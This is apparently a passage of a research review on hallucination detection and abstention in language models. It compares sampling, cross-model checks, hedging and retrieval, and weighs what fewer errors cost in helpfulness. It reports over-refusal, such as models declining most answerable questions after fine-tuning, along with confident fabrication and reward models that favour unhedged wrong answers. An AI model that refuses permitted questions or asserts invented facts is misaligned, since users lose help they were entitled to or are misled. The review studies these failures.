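| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

When the temperature is raised from 0.7 to 1.0, Mistral repeats many of its wrong answers less often, but mostly gives other wrong answers instead. Error detection barely improves, because correct answers also vary more across samples. The AUROC of agreement among samples rises only from 0.535 to 0.548.

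The recurrence rates at $T = 1$ are surprisingly low. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 should recur in about 81% of samples ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$). The table may count only errors that recurred in all ten samples, in which case individual repeats are more common than these rates indicate.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones, which is close to chance. Huang and colleagues also compared several signals on answers with confidence above 0.95. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. The probability of a single answer did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, and needed no extra samples. This comparison leaves out the less confident errors, which resampling is best at finding and which made up about nine in ten of the post-trained Mistral's wrong answers.

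Huang and colleagues then tried five defenses that need no retraining:

- a prompt that invites the model to admit doubt
- a second turn in which the model reviews its answer
- a comparison of several samples
- a decoding method called DoLa, which contrasts the model's final layer with an earlier one
- a limit on entropy

These removed between 4.8% and 8.3% of the confident errors of Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that such defenses can remove at most about 8%, but this ceiling applies only to settings that keep at least 97% of the confident right answers. Looser settings removed far more:

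| | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, entropy limit | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entropy limit | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt inviting doubt | 74.8% | 65.2% |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for errors. In the main test, Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. If the figures in the last row apply to that test, the prompt would remove about 1,320 errors and lose about 1,790 right answers, which would raise the score only if the penalty were more than about 1.4 points per error. However, the figures for this prompt are unreliable, because the paper's main results attach the same 65.2% to Llama 3 8B, where the prompt removed only 5.6% of the errors.

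The comparison of samples was also a weak version of the method. According to the paper's appendix, the program drew five samples and abstained only if no answer appeared at least three times. It would abstain on UNSURE 34% of the time, compared with 98% under the unanimity rule. In four models, it removed 1.5% to 6.3% of confident errors, but by the same measure, simply rerunning greedy decoding removed 0.5% to 3.7%. Requiring unanimity would catch more errors, but the high recurrence rates limit the gain.

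### Whether other studies agree

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found a similar weakness in a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. They drew ten samples per question at $T = 1$ on most of their seven test sets. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the test set, all the samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations.

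Some of this comes from the way the program groups answers. The 99% figure is for summaries of financial texts, where two long answers can be very similar overall and still differ in one number. Measuring degrees of similarity instead of using fixed groups raised the AUROC on these summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. Pawar and colleagues also combined token probabilities across the ten samples. On GPT-5.4, this method beat standard semantic entropy on every test set, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, but it still missed hallucinations that were both consistent and highly probable.

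*HACK* (2025) likewise found hallucinations with low semantic entropy in Mistral models at $T = 1$, and more of them at $T = 0.5$. Li and colleagues found a repeat rate of about 12% in Llama 3 8B, far below 68%, but their figure covers all hallucinations, not just confident ones, and counts only repeats with the same wording. In these studies, some errors recur and resampling can't detect them, but the share that recurs depends heavily on the model, the questions and the definition.

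Resampling can still catch many wrong answers. The two-answer check of Kalai and colleagues withheld about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on SimpleQA, which has many obscure questions that a model answers with a different guess each time.

Samples can also help during training, when an answer key is available. *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026) distinguishes "stably wrong" questions, where a model keeps giving the same false answer, from "dispersed wrong" ones, where its false answers vary. Li, He and colleagues trained two models to state a confidence that depends on this pattern. Across six question sets, average ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.06 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.67. But their formula sets a target confidence of 0.25 for a stably wrong question and close to 0 for a fully dispersed one. This teaches the model to be more confident in the errors that resampling misses, though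 most thresholds would still block an answer with a confidence of 0.25.

### Variety across prompts

Rewording a question, unlike drawing more samples, can change the model's probabilities. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any combination gives the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite way, for errors that change from sample to sample.

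Language models produce both semantic illusions and confabulations, and about ten paraphrases are enough to sort most questions into one kind or the other. When Kim and colleagues reexamined 14 published methods, those meant to correct hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

The models rarely answered even the correctable questions correctly. The median share of right answers across paraphrases was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so a majority vote over paraphrases would usually still be wrong. Disagreement among the answers is more useful, because the program can abstain when it finds any. If each paraphrase has a 17% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of ten will do so 84% of the time.

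A single right answer among many attempts may also be luck. If a program samples CONFIDENTLY WRONG 30 times at $T = 1$ with the same wording, the right answer appears at least once 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend greedy or low-temperature decoding for labeling, which largely avoids such lucky answers.

Arana and colleagues report a larger effect from a new prompt that asked the models to reason step by step on every question. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 100%, so the prompt corrected all 40 unanimous errors. A perfect score by four models on exam questions is hard to believe, and the result needs repeating on a larger test.

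### Variety across models

A different model may not share the first one's false belief. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, split uncertainty into two parts:

$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \text{average similarity of one model's answers}$$
$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \text{average similarity between its answers and other models' answers}$$

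The difference $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{within}}$ measures disagreement across models. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, $U_{\text{within}}$ is only 0.06 on CONFIDENTLY WRONG. If a second model gives the true answer a probability of 0.90 and each of the other answers 0.05, $U_{\text{total}}$ rises to 0.93. On KNOWN, a second model with the same probabilities as the first leaves $U_{\text{total}}$ at 0.08, so a threshold on $U_{\text{total}}$ can separate the two questions. But if the second model has learned the same falsehood, CONFIDENTLY WRONG again looks slightly more reliable than KNOWN.

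Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different companies, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. They compared two samples from each model with ten from a single model, keeping the total equal. Total uncertainty ranked errors better and gave better abstention. Disagreement across models was most informative where each model's own answers varied little. Even among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, wrong answers had clearly more disagreement across models than right ones. This is direct evidence that a second model can expose errors that resampling misses, at least on questions with a single right answer.

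Rushdi, Khan and Akengin (2026), in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, applied the idea to quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith, which language models sometimes misquote. Their system compared seven outputs from several model families on each passage and abstained when agreement fell below a threshold chosen on a calibration set. It abstained on 44% of the passages and was 94% accurate on the rest. These figures come from a development set because the official test set's labels are not public.

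A cheaper approach is to fine-tune several versions of one model. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train five small sets of added weights, called adapters, on the same data with different settings. The system commits to answer $a$ only if

$$\min_m p_m(a) > \max_m p_m(b) \quad \text{for every other answer } b$$

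where $p_m$ is the probability under adapter $m$. If the five versions give an answer between 0.45 and 0.60 and its closest rival between 0.30 and 0.40, the system commits. If the rival reaches 0.50 in any version, the system returns both answers instead.

On multiple-choice tests, the system answered 73% to 91% of questions and was right on 89% to 98% of those. On open questions with a supporting text, it was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy at the same coverage. However, all five versions share the same pretrained model. Their answers can differ on points the fine-tuning data left open, but a falsehood from pretraining is likely to appear in all of them.

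### Computing cost

Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one, although the program has to process the question only once. The extra computation is small for a name or a date but large for an answer that follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers' meanings. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which means 90 checks if the program tests each pair in both directions.

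Steered sampling compares meanings at every token. If it considers 50 candidates at each of 20 positions and compares them with four earlier answers, the fifth sample alone requires 4,000 comparisons. Park and Cho's method therefore needs fewer samples but may not be faster on short answers. Using several model families keeps the number of samples the same but requires access to all the models, while adapters share most of their weights.

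A program that requires unanimity can stop at the first disagreement. It would then need about 2.5 samples on average for UNSURE instead of five, but still about 4.7 for KNOWN and CONFIDENTLY WRONG, so most of the sampling would be on questions where the samples agree.

Disagreement between samples can also indicate where extra computation is useful. Arana and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning only when the five samples differed, which used 738,000 tokens, compared with 952,000 when the same prompt was applied in every case. Accuracy reached 92.3%, the most this approach could achieve, because the 40 unanimous errors never triggered a second attempt.

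Answers sampled for the same question often share long identical stretches, and *Decoding Memories* (2025) reuses these instead of computing them again. With two older models, several detection methods remained about as accurate or became slightly more accurate. A lower temperature allows more reuse but hides some of the disagreement that the samples are supposed to reveal, so the study used 0.8 as a compromise.

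## What fewer confident errors cost in helpfulness

Every method for reducing confident errors can have drawbacks for the user. A confidence threshold withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones, training can make a model worse at other tasks, and comparing samples takes extra computation. Whether fewer confident errors justify these drawbacks depends on what counts as help.

### The parts of helpfulness

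The usual measure is how many correct answers the model still gives. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls a question "known" if the original model answered it correctly and "unknown" if it didn't. After training, the model should still answer the known questions correctly and abstain on the unknown ones. This is easy to count, but a single answer per question is a noisy test. UNSURE is a known question under greedy decoding, so declining to answer it counts as a loss, even though the model would get 60% of similar questions wrong.

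Coverage matters separately because a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, even if the answer would have been wrong. General ability is the model's performance on tasks the method was not meant to affect, such as mathematics or programming. User preference is how people rate the responses they get. A response can also be partly useful, for instance by giving the right decade when the user asked for a year.

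### The same drop in errors at different prices

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Three invented systems, Selective, Blunt and Strict, reduce its 40 errors. Selective and Blunt both cut them to 20, but Selective loses 3 right answers and Blunt loses 20. Strict cuts errors to 5 and loses 25 right answers. The last four columns give the total score when a right answer earns 1 point and an error subtracts $L$ points.

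| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | $L=0$ | $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Selective | 57 | 20 | 23 | 57 | 37 | −3 | −123 |
| Blunt | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | −20 | −140 |
| Strict | 35 | 5 | 60 | 35 | 30 | 20 | −10 |

Selective beats Blunt at every penalty, although both cut errors by half. Blunt beats the original model only if the penalty for an error, $L$, is more than 1 point. The best choice is the original model below $L = 0.15$, Selective from there to about 1.5, and Strict from there to 7. Above 7, a program that never answers does better than any of them.

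OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, rank declining to answer below a right answer but above a wrong one. On this view, an honest "I don't know" is part of being helpful, because it spares the user a falsehood and leaves them free to look elsewhere. This ranking is hard to dispute, but it is consistent with any penalty above zero for wrong answers, so we can't use it to choose between Selective and Strict.

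One objection to cautious models is commercial. Live Science argued that people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Critics also object that cautious models refuse questions they could answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it gave, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

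### Testing the claim that helpfulness survives

The claim that raising uncertainty reduces confident errors without harming helpfulness needs four premises:

1. Uncertainty rises on the questions that the model gets confidently wrong.
2. Right answers still reach the user.
3. The model stays as capable at other tasks.
4. Whatever replaces a false answer serves the user at least as well.

Methods that rely on the model's existing confidence do worst at preventing confident errors, because a threshold applied from outside the model and a vote among one model's samples both let confidently wrong answers through. TruthRL, BDM-DPO and comparing answers from different models did better.

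The second premise rarely holds in full. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check removed more wrong answers than right ones, and a unanimity rule would do the same on Arana and colleagues' samples, but both lose some right answers. Showing the user a single random sample is worse, since it adds errors on questions like UNSURE. Label smoothing barely changes accuracy and withholds no answers by itself. Right answers are withheld only when a program applies a threshold to the smoothed probabilities. TruthRL with retrieved documents had the best result, with more right answers and fewer than half as many errors.

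Sampling and outside selectors, such as the one Terven and colleagues trained, easily satisfy the third premise because they don't change the answering model's weights. Training the answering model is riskier. R-Tuning left a model almost unable to answer school mathematics problems, though TruthRL did not. BDM-DPO preserved general ability, but an entropy bonus can cause entropy explosion, and higher entropy was associated with worse programming performance.

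The claim is therefore false as a general rule, though some systems nearly satisfy the first three premises. Whether the fourth holds depends on how people respond to abstentions and warnings.

### Over-abstention after fine-tuning

A model can also lose more right answers outside its training setting. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 700 can be answered from the March 2025 version of the game's wiki, and the other 300 concern features that were documented there only later. A program gives the model five passages from the March 2025 version, and the model may also use its own memory.

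Trust-Align is a pair of Qwen models trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The table compares them with the same models before this training. Accuracy is the average score over all 700 answerable questions, with half a point for a partly right answer.

| | Unanswerable: admits not knowing | Answerable: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 22.7% |
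| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 24.5% |

Both Trust-Align models attempted fewer than 44% of the answerable questions. Before tuning, the 3B model scored 43% on the questions that the tuned version declined, which implies a score of about 57% on the rest. For the 7B model, the figures are 52% and about 65%. The questions that the tuned models declined were somewhat harder, but the difference is small for such a large loss of coverage.

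Whether this is over-abstention depends on the penalty, $L$. At $L = 1$, where the threshold is 0.5, declining these questions made little difference on average. At $L = 3$, declining them was correct, but the models should have declined most of the other questions too.

Thakur and colleagues point out that Trust-Align's developers never meant it to answer from memory, so the test measures how well the training transfers to another setting. A prompt can have a similar effect. When Thakur and colleagues told six ordinary models to answer only from a supplied passage, the models declined 33% to 78% of a sample of answerable questions. With a prompt that allowed memory, they declined 5% to 19%. The passage often lacked the answer, so a model that followed the stricter prompt had to decline questions it could have answered from memory.

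### Preferring a false answer to none

To find out how people react to abstentions, Nahar and colleagues had 599 participants rate a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were true and others deliberately false. Depending on the version, none, two or four responses were refusals such as "I am unable to answer that question."

On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, participants rated false answers about 0.75 points lower than true ones. They recognized that the false answers were less accurate but still preferred them to refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.91 when there were two refusals but made no reliable difference when there were four.

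Overall ratings of the chatbot, which covered trust, usefulness and the intention to use it again, didn't differ between the versions. Four refusals out of 18 is 22%, so this is some evidence against the commercial complaint, at least for abstention rates below the 30% discussed in Live Science. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the version that never refused 0.41 points higher than the other versions.

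The participants had no rival chatbot to switch to and nothing to lose by believing a falsehood, so real customers could behave differently. The participants rated the cautious chatbot's answers as no more accurate than those of the chatbot that never refused.

People trust a chatbot much less once they learn that its answer was false. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer each and then revealed whether it was right. Among those who had seen a confidence rating with the answer, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. A wrong answer therefore lowered trust about three times as much as a right answer raised it, although the evidence for that ratio is limited because each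 person saw only one screenshot.

### Reward models that mark down doubt

Developers may reward confident guessing if they train on ratings that people give before learning the truth. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in five reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some right and wrong answers. In their view, a good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

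All five reward models preferred wrong answers without the hedge. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. A similar preference in training data could help explain why confident errors more than doubled during preference optimization in Tulu 3.

The bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, then scaled the difference to a vector $u$ of length 1. Subtracting this direction from each activation $h$ gives

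$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

After this change, the reward models preferred direct wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they hadn't. Their performance on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly.

### Hedged wording and confidence labels

A hedge adds a warning but keeps the answer, so the user loses no information. Hedging helps only if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, and models place them poorly when they aren't asked to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

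*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how better-placed hedges could help. In one version of a collaborative task, when the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the model was wrong, people accepted 34% of those errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another version, the model's own entropy determined where the hedges went, and 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on hedged errors and by 18 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically reliable.

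Confidence labels shown outside the text have the same weakness. Warren and colleagues assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about as much as being right did. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so a badly calibrated label can mislead people as easily as a good one can help them. In interviews, people also disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer.

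Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that more detailed displays didn't solve the problem. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Final decisions right | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link |
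|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | no significant change |

None of the uncertainty displays made people's decisions significantly more accurate. Marking individual words increased agreement with the model, and marking reasoning steps made people check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident estimates may partly explain these results, because their study deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates instead of selecting good ones.

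### Saying what is missing

An abstention is more useful if it tells the user what would make the question answerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 3B to do this. In one of their examples, the model must find $x^2 + y$ given a definition of the number $x$ but not of $y$. A good response is to say "I don't know" and point out that $y$ is missing.

The model was first fine-tuned on 4,600 examples and then trained with GRPO on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. On answerable problems, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable problems, the reward for "I don't know" is 0.3, or 1 if a second model judges that the explanation identifies what is missing, and any other response gets 0.

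These rewards differ from calibrated abstention. Let $a$ be the probability that a question is answerable, $p$ the chance of getting it right if it is, and $c$ the reward for abstaining on an unanswerable one. Answering earns $ap$ on average and abstaining earns $(1-a)c - a$, so abstaining pays when

$$a < \frac{c}{1 + p + c}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a good explanation ($c = 1$), the model should abstain if the question has less than a 40% chance of being answerable. If the question is certain to be answerable, the model should guess, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Abstain-R1 therefore targets flawed questions more than gaps in the model's knowledge.

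The table gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions from several fields. I counted an answerable question as wrong if the model neither got it right nor declined to answer.

| | Answerable: right | Declined | Wrong | Unanswerable: declined | Also named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
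| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 32.0% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1 correctly explained what was missing from unanswerable questions more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which did so 46.5% of the time. Compared with the original model, this improvement didn't come at the expense of answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues conclude. But the same training without unanswerable questions would have produced 10 more right answers per hundred (last row). On answerable questions alone, giving up those answers is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least slightly more than 1 point. The trade is better where unanswerable questions are common, because the model improves on those.

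The results on the Minecraft test were less favorable. Abstain-R1 abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5 3B under the standard prompt. But Qwen reached 75.7% when Thakur and colleagues gave it Abstain-R1's prompt, so the prompt's wording accounted for 40 points of the 52-point difference. Abstain-R1 was also less accurate on the answerable questions, at 44.9% against 49.1% for Qwen under the standard prompt. Its developers had trained it without retrieved documents, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

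### A less specific answer

If a model doesn't know the year, it may still know the decade. Let a less specific answer be worth $v$ when it is true, where $v$ lies between 0 and 1, and suppose it costs $L$ when it is false. With a probability $q$ of being true, it beats abstaining when

$$q > \frac{L}{v + L}$$

A vague answer is worth less than an exact one, so a model needs to be more confident that it is correct before giving it. If knowing the season is worth half as much as knowing the date, a model that is 80% sure of the season should give it at $L = 1$, where the threshold is 0.67, but abstain at $L = 3$, where the threshold is 0.86.

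*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a program that automatically makes answers vaguer. The program samples 100 answers and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common group and adds the groups closest to it until they cover a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a statement that fits every answer in these groups and excludes the rest. A calibration set determines how large the share must be for the statements to be true as often as the developer requires.

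In one example, a model wrongly named Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. A vaguer version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also false, but dropping "central or eastern" made it true. On SimpleQA, a small Llama model gave true answers more often than GPT-4o by answering less specifically, and it declined no questions.

The comparison favors vagueness because the grader accepts any relevant statement that is consistent with the correct answer, however little information it contains. Jiang and colleagues found that the statements contained steadily less information as they became vaguer. The method also depends on variety among the samples. For CONFIDENTLY WRONG, the false answer alone accounts for 97% of the samples, so the program would leave that answer unchanged unless the required share were above 97%.

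### Looking the answer up

Retrieval can both reduce errors and increase correct answers, because it gives the model information it lacked. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on the Minecraft questions, testing some both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 set-ups in total. These are the averages.

| | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy | Unanswerable: admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
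| No documents | 90.6% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| One search | 97.3% | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Up to two further searches | 97.9% | 69.3% | 46.4% |

One search improved all three measures. Further searches added less than a point of accuracy and made the models less likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. For example, the old wiki doesn't mention a creature called the Sulfur Cube. When asked about it, GPT-OSS 120B answered from memory with three made-up varieties. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After more searches, it retrieved a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature and described the Magma Cube instead.

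Models also sometimes treat a gap in the documents as proof that something doesn't exist. Copper horse armor gives 4 armor points, but Qwen3 32B answered that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give none. With one search, such denials made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions. A user who had just seen the armor in the game would notice the mistake, but it might go undetected if a program acted on the answer.
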